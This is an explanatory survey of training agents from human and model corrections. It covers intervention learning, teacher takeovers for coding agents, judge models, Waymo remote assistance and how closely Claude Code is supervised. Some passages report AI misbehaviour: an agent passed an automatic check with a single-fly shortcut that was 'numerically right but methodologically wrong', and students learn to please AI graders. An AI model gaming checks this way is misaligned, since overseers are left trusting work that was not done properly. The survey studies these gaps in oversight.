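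In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) treat the steps where the overseer left the agent alone as good enough, the last stretch before a takeover as bad, and the takeover itself as something to copy. The learner then fits a score that separates good-enough actions from bad ones. They prove that yes-or-no feedback, such as an emergency stop, can be enough to learn a policy that stays within what the overseer accepts nearly as well as possible.

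In a test with a human driver and a one-tenth-scale car, the method marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. It needed 311 steps of human control before the car could take a right turn without hitting anything, while HG-DAgger, which learns only from the takeovers, needed 223. But HG-DAgger's final policy steered less smoothly, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the person. The takeovers mostly showed abrupt rescues, so HG-DAgger learned how to recover from trouble but got little training in avoiding it.

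Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before each intervention and 0 for every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to make interventions rarer. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment instead of learning not to get so close.

In the simulations, one program demonstrated actions and a second decided when to intervene. The second program estimated how well the agent's action and the demonstrator's would turn out, and usually intervened when the demonstrator's was clearly better. The table shows results for a two-legged walking robot whose demonstrator scored only about 20 on a scale where 100 is a very good policy.

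| Method | Final score |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 12 |
| RLIF with random interventions | 19 |
| RLIF with a weak judge (trained on data from a policy scoring 10) | 34 |
| RLIF with a moderate judge (60) | 67 |
| RLIF with a strong judge (110) | 103 |

With a strong judge, the agent far outperformed its demonstrator, which an agent that only copies can't be expected to do, but most of that advantage disappeared with a weak judge. Luo and colleagues also prove that, apart from an error term, their method does at least as well as the better of the judge and the demonstrator. An overseer's poor skill at the task therefore matters much less if the overseer can judge performance well.

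The method also worked with a human operator, who supervised a robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts. However, someone still had to watch. In the simulations, the agent practised for 100 rounds of five runs each. It had to make mistakes to learn which ones drew an intervention, so the method is poorly suited to tasks where mistakes can't be undone.

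### When outcomes are hard to judge

Spencer and colleagues' method and RLIF both depend on people objecting to bad actions. If the testers in the Claude Code study had been training an agent by Spencer and colleagues' method, 86 per cent of the dangerous commands would have been recorded as good enough. The proof for RLIF assumes that the overseer steps in more than half the time when an action is clearly worse, but the testers stepped in about one time in seven.

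A low rejection rate is still useful if people reject bad actions more often than good ones. Claude Code's users reject about 3 per cent of all permission requests. If we ignore the difference between testers and users, roughly 100 examples of each kind of command would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 13.6 per cent rejection rate from a 3 per cent one. Distinguishing the 5 per cent rate from late in a session from 3 per cent would take about 1,500 of each.

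Inconsistent judgements also impair learning. When Spencer and colleagues used a network that scored similar-looking moments of a racing game very differently, the learner's performance plateaued at a level set by that inconsistency. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that methods of this kind work well only when people intervene consistently.

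Anyone can see whether a peg is in its hole, but the result of an analysis can look right when the work behind it is wrong. Passi and Singh describe a laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, and their leader called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

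If the overseers had stepped in only when an answer was wrong, an agent trained to avoid interventions would have earned the same reward for the shortcut as for the proper analysis. It would have had no reason to choose the proper analysis, which takes more work. Gao and colleagues recommend learning from rewards when expert actions are expensive but outcomes can be verified, but in the fruit-fly task, checking the final numbers wasn't enough to verify the work.

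Checking how an agent worked takes much longer than approving a command. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute. If one such answer in 100 contained an error, an overseer who caught every error would still read for about 50 hours to find each one.

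Someone who knows the subject can find quicker checks. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to identify when a fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as the fly walks. If they don't, something is wrong. This check takes only a moment, but it can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

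## Can another model supply the corrections?

People get tired, react late and can label only a few states an hour, so developers of language-model agents have tried using a stronger model as the expert. It can read an agent's run at any time and write a reply for every state in it. Developers usually call this model the *teacher* and the agent in training the *student*.

The main experiments are in software repair. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code, and must find the fault, edit the files and submit a fix. Tests then check whether the fix works. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in both studies below, contains 500 such tasks from real projects.

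### A takeover at a random turn

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* turns the takeover into a way of generating training data:

1. The student starts work on a bug, and a program picks a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. At that turn, the teacher takes over and works until the end. It sees the whole history but not the fact that another model wrote it.
3. The program discards the run if the final code fails any test, or if the run contains a repetitive loop.
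4. The student trains on the teacher's turns only.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The teacher then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

Under DAgger, the teacher would have labeled each of those 29 turns while the student kept acting, so the teacher's suggestions would never have been tested. Letting the teacher take over and continue to the end makes it possible to test them. But DAgger's no-regret guarantee then no longer applies, because the states after the switch result from the teacher's actions, not the student's.

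The larger of two student models had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 runs by its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the effect of further training on this model.

| Further training data | Tasks resolved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 complete teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete teacher runs | 40.0% |
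| The same, without removing loops | 36.4% |
| The same, but also training on the student's own turns | 31.8% |

A mixture of 1,922 runs did better than 3,000 complete teacher runs, but the difference was only 15 tasks out of 500, and some of it may be luck. A 7-billion-parameter student also gained more from takeovers than from complete runs. Mixing the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone. One likely reason is that takeovers contain few examples of how to begin a task well, since the student usually handles the beginning and doesn't train on its own turns.

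### A label at every turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original method. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random. The teacher writes a reply at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on the teacher's replies. The teacher acted on every turn in the first round, on 80 per cent of turns in the second and on 60 per cent in each of the last three.

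The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised in coding. Each round used 512 tasks. In a second version, the student handled the opening turns, the teacher handled the rest, and the teacher labelled both parts.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
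| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Control mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These figures cover the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Li and colleagues could run. This benchmark has long been too easy for leading models, so the results are useful only for comparing ways to train small models. With mixed control, the smaller student solved about 18 more tasks than with the next best established recipe, and the larger student solved about 17 more. Either lead could be partly luck, but the methods ranked in the same order for both students.

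The recipes also used different amounts of data. Behaviour cloning used 684 runs, mixed control could draw on up to 2,560, and reinforcement learning used only 293 different tasks. A comparison with equal numbers of training samples partly controls for this difference. On 100 of the benchmark's tasks, the smaller student reached 26 per cent with mixed control, while with cloning it peaked at 20 per cent and then fell to 19.

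DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's share of control to approach zero, but in this experiment it never fell below 60 per cent. At that level, the student controls all of any given five consecutive turns only about 1 per cent of the time. It therefore practised mostly on states that the teacher had recently corrected, and seldom on states it had reached after a long stretch of its own mistakes. The experiment shows that this much exposure can help, but not what would happen if the teacher had less control.

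### On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* lets the student produce the whole run. The teacher doesn't write replies of its own. It reads the student's replies and works out how likely it would have been to write each word fragment. The training signal for a fragment is

log(p_teacher/p_student),

where the two p's are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to it. If the student gave a fragment a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the fragment less likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher 0.8, the signal is +0.7, and training makes it more likely.

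This gives feedback on every fragment in states that the student itself reached. Scoring existing text also takes less computation than writing new text. But the method requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for their closed models, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's replies.

In on-policy distillation, a weak student may never try the right command, so the teacher cannot score it highly, whereas a DAgger label contains the command. The student's early runs may also go wrong so soon that the teacher mostly scores situations from which the student cannot recover. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student resolved 13 of the 100 test tasks with on-policy distillation and 20 with mixed control.

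The same signal, averaged over the student's own runs and with its sign reversed, measures how far the student is from its teacher. Li and colleagues found that cloning first lowered this distance from about 0.27 to 0.10, but training on more recordings of the teacher then raised it to 0.126. With mixed control, it stayed near 0.10.

### What a label costs when nobody writes it

To label one turn of a software agent's run, a person has to read the history, understand the code and write the next command. Suppose this takes five minutes. Li and colleagues say that their students' runs typically ended within about 40 turns. Five rounds of 512 runs, at 40 turns each, contain about 100,000 turns, which would take one person 8,500 hours to label, or more than four years of full-time work. If a model's label costs two cents, labelling them all costs about $2,000, and many copies of the model can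 work at once.

The cost ratio c also changes. Labeling a step of the student's run takes a model about as much work as taking a step of its own, since both require reading a history and writing a reply. That puts c close to 1, apart from the cost of running the student. In Li and Zhang's analysis, interactive labels on the student's runs are more cost-effective if c is well below R/μ. Suppose a fix that passes the tests earns one point, and no single wrong step lowers the teacher's chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. R/μ is then 10, and interactive labels are clearly more cost-effective. If one wrong step can make the task impossible, R/μ is 1 and the advantage disappears.

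Labelling every state is wasteful when the agent would learn the same thing from neighbouring states, but at these prices the waste hardly matters. Developers also need a gate less during training, because they no longer have to ration the expert's attention.

People still have to collect the tasks, make sure that the tests run and measure the right thing, and look at the data. In the study of random takeovers, about 8 per cent of the runs used to train the smaller student contained loops, such as reading the same files over and over, even though every one of those runs had passed its tests. Training with the loops left in lowered this student's score on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks, from 13.3 to 11 per cent. After the researchers found the problem and wrote a rule to remove the loops, training raised the score from 13.3 to 17 per cent.

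### A teacher has to be better where the student is

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a stronger teacher. Their teacher attempted each of 2,338 training tasks once and passed the tests on 684 of them, or 29 per cent. After training with mixed control, the 8B student resolved 19 of 100 other tasks from the same collection. If the two sets are equally hard, the student could gain about another ten points by matching its teacher, and copying alone gives no reason to expect more.

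A teacher that does well from the start of a task may also do worse when it takes over partway through another model's attempt. There is a hint of this in the study of random takeovers. Its training problems came from earlier runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a model was known to be able to solve them. When the 32B student began the work and Claude took over, the combined runs solved 62 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the student alone. Some of the remaining failures may be bad luck, since a model that fixes a bug once can fail the next time, but others probably come from the state in which the student left the task. In those cases, μ is large even with a much stronger expert.

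Teacher models can form a chain, as in that study, where the 7B student learned from a 32B model that had itself learned from Claude. The chain ends at the strongest model, because its developers have no better model to use as a teacher. Training it on a weaker model's replies would mostly make its behaviour worse.

The researchers suggest three other sources of expert behaviour: people, extra computation and privileged information such as hints. The last two let a model produce its own expert examples, because it can do better with a hint or ten attempts than it does normally. An agent that solves a task in 20 per cent of attempts will solve it at least once in ten tries about 89 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. But the developers need some way to identify the successful attempt before they can train on it.

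### Checkable outcomes in place of a teacher

In software repair, tests can do this. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method in the table, gives the student eight attempts at each task, then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. If all eight fail, the student learns nothing from them because they are equally bad.

An agent that has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt fails all eight about two-thirds of the time, while an agent with a 50 per cent chance gets the same result on all eight less than 1 per cent of the time. These figures are rough guides because real tasks vary in difficulty, but they suggest why test results alone helped the small students so little. They also suggest that strong agents, which have no teacher, can learn more from outcomes than weak agents can.

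In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and read the new benchmark scores. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and they did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve the results.

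No human had to judge the agents' individual steps in this experiment, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number.

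### Judging work that is hard to check

Where no test exists, a model might still help by judging which of two pieces of work is better. Its judgements could train an agent even if the model couldn't do the work itself. Such judging can succeed on narrow questions, as with the Claude Code classifier that stopped 89 per cent of dangerous commands.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a much broader kind of judgement. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals for research in their field, all written by a model. Each researcher worked alone at first, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. The study used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. The test is whether a model picks the same proposal as that researcher. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers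 would pick the same one 77 per cent of the time.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the worst scored about 41. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually give between 40 and 60 per cent, and if all 19 models had guessed, the chance of at least one reaching 60 would have been roughly even. Fable 5's result probably isn't all luck, because its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. Skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement here. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general agent tests.

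Some of the errors arose because the models often judged a proposal by how well it answered its set question, although both they and the researchers had instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, it must have been right in only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also move a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

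If the model's mistakes were random, the rule from Sekhari and colleagues' bounds would apply, and a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time would need about seven times as many labels as one that is right 77 per cent of the time. The computation for those extra labels would be affordable, but they don't help on pairs that the model usually gets wrong. A student may also learn to produce whatever its judge rates highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at doing this for AI graders.

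The benchmark measures agreement with a small group of researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the model might do better with more time and information.

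People were not reliable judges here either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent among strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and rose further when only large score differences counted. Four researchers each spent about half an hour on each of 45 questions, a total of 90 hours, to produce 92 usable comparisons. At about an hour of expert time per comparison, 14,000 such labels would take seven years of full-time work.

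## What do deployed systems pay for human help?

Waymo's driverless taxis and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, both call on people for help, and the companies have published figures on this. Neither system was trained by imitation alone. Claude, the language model behind Claude Code, first learned by imitation, predicting a very large amount of text, much of it written by people. Developers then train such models further on example replies and by reinforcement learning. Waymo's researchers have published methods that combine copying human drivers with reinforcement learning, but the company doesn't say in its accounts of remote help how the cars now on the road combine the two.

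These figures therefore show what human help costs once an agent can do most of its work alone, rather than testing the guarantees for DAgger. People help mainly to finish the current ride or task, and any use of that help in training is secondary.

### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants who neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends them a question, and it can use or reject their answer. Because the software initiates these requests, Waymo doesn't pay anyone to watch uneventful driving.

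In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per assistant, and each week it drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. If staffing is constant day and night, the assistants work about 11,760 hours a week, which averages about 1 minute 46 seconds of paid time per ride.

The figure of 43 vehicles per assistant includes parked and charging cars. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, driving 4 million miles a week takes 200,000 hours, so about 1,200 cars are moving at a typical moment, or 17 per assistant. The figure also excludes off-duty assistants. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, or one for every ten vehicles.

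Waymo then served six US cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was operating in 13 metropolitan areas but not disclosing exact fleet sizes. The ratio may have risen or fallen since February.

### How often do the cars ask?

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often people intervene to help their self-driving vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The truck company Aurora replied only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility objected that such figures aren't comparable between companies, and Waymo called its own figures a trade secret.

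Staffing is a poor measure of how much help the cars need unless we also know how often they request it. Waymo told Markey in a letter that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. If each lasts ten seconds, a fully occupied assistant could answer 360 requests an hour, or about 11 per ride. The staffing ratio would be the same if the cars made one request per 50 rides and the assistants were idle most of the time.

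The letter also says that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile have fallen, but it gives no figures for either. Requesting help early makes sense when the car can keep driving while it waits, since an unnecessary request takes at most a few seconds of someone's attention.

Markey's office also compared *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the assistant. A dash means its report gives no figure.

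| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats the longer delays as a safety risk, though it notes that no research has established what latency makes remote assistance dangerous. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second that a signal takes to or from the Philippines, and 67 metres in five seconds, a plausible time for a person to look at the scene and answer. The remote assistant's response time therefore matters much more than the distance to the call centre, though neither matters much if the car has stopped.

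### When many cars ask at once

Averages also hide sudden peaks in demand for help. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm this. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some late answers added to the congestion.

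If each answer takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time, seventy assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If 800 cars request help at once, the last one waits nearly six minutes. To keep waits short on such a day, a company would have to pay for assistants who have little to do on ordinary days. Christiano had raised the same concern about cautious imitators.

More assistants might not have been enough. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each request concerns one car and goes to whichever assistant is available.

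The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands. Total requests for human help could therefore rise as Waymo enters new cities, even if requests per mile fall on familiar streets.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The clearest public account of an assistant's mistake is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped on an undivided five-lane road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

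An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. Another car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

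The car had been right to stop, but the human's answer led it to commit a traffic violation. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can do this when its sensors contradict the advice. For example, Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. In Austin, the software had requested help with what it was unsure of, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the answer.

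Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence or was looking at outdated images. The assistant was at a US centre, so the overseas staffing that the office criticises was not the cause here. The NTSB is still investigating. Five human drivers who could see the bus directly also passed it, so knowing the local rules doesn't guarantee following them.

Austin's school district had complained about such incidents for months. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 after meeting district officials, and in December it announced a recall to update 3,067 vehicles. The district then reported the case of 12 January and another two days later. The NTSB is also investigating a pass on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. A school official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning" and that human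 drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

The incidents show that the updates did not solve the problem, but whether the cars improved is unclear because the number of stopped buses they encountered is unknown. Better recognition software also can't prevent every such case if the car still requests help and the human assistant answers wrongly. Waymo bars assistants who make such mistakes from live work until they have had more training.

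### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Claude Code's users oversee the agent themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent by default still asked for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

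Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A *turn* is the stretch of work between a user's prompt and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would need more human input.

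Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. In 32 per cent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32 per cent applies to experienced users, they supply context or correct the agent in about three turns out of 100.

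The agent stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Other reasons include clarifying a vague request (13 per cent) and seeking approval (11 per cent). Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but says Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

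In most of these stops, the agent is clarifying what the user wants, not checking whether it is about to make a mistake. An agent could be good at asking which of two designs the user prefers and still delete the wrong file without asking.

Usage on Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, suggests that people supervise complex work less closely. Some human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight such actions. A model made all these classifications, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

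Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a newer study of about 400,000 sessions, shows roughly how much there is to check. A typical session has about four turns, and in each the agent takes about ten actions and writes 2,400 words on average. Reading this output at 240 words a minute would take about 40 minutes per session. People who know the subject well get about 3,200 words per prompt, compared with 600 for novices, so the people best able to check the work also have the most to read.

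Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Most people evidently don't supervise every step, so they could miss a shortcut like the one in the fruit-fly analysis.

### Reviewing twice as much code

In most software companies, a second developer reviews a change before it becomes part of the product. The change and its discussion are called a *pull request*. Companies already record this form of human correction, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review when output doubled.

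In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

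The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 150 |
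| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Commented reviews rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer did about as many as before. The extra pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human. Some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show how many. Automated reviewers did much of the additional reviewing, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

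The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reversals also depend on someone noticing a problem, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so results elsewhere may differ.

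In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*) found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. This suggests that automated review doesn't by itself relieve people, but the result is correlational, and the developers who were struggling most may have been the ones who turned to AI.

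The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, or 15 to 25 per cent of a 40-hour week. Seventy-one per cent said their reviewing had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 56 per cent said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Reviewers need to understand the project to make those checks, so the work is harder to hand to someone new.

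### Missed errors and later corrections

Usage records contain only the errors that somebody noticed, so the same interruption rate is consistent with different numbers of missed errors. Suppose a coding agent errs in 10 of every 100 turns, and new users interrupt five of those and miss the other five. If experienced users interrupt nine, they may have become better at noticing errors and miss only one. Or they may be giving the agent harder tasks, on which it errs in 18 of every 100 turns, and still miss half of the errors, which is nine.

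Approval rates have the same limitation, so Anthropic's controlled test of human approval used planted commands it knew were dangerous. Waymo checks a sample of its assistants' answers for correctness, but that can't reveal mistakes on drives where the car never asked for help. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded passing vehicles whether or not the cars had asked, but few tasks have such an independent record.

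The records also don't show whether corrections reduce the need for later ones. Motional says that plans its assistants have reviewed can become training data, which would make them much like DAgger's labels. About 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6 per cent did by March 2026. Total requests would have fallen by 89 per cent if the number of other requests stayed the same, but hardly changed if that number grew tenfold. In its letter, Motional attributes the shift to better lane changes and avoidance, but doesn't say whether the reviewed plans contributed.

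Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The models, the product and the users' habits may all have changed in that time. To isolate the effect of corrections, a company would have to train the same agent with and without them and count how often each version needs help on the same work.
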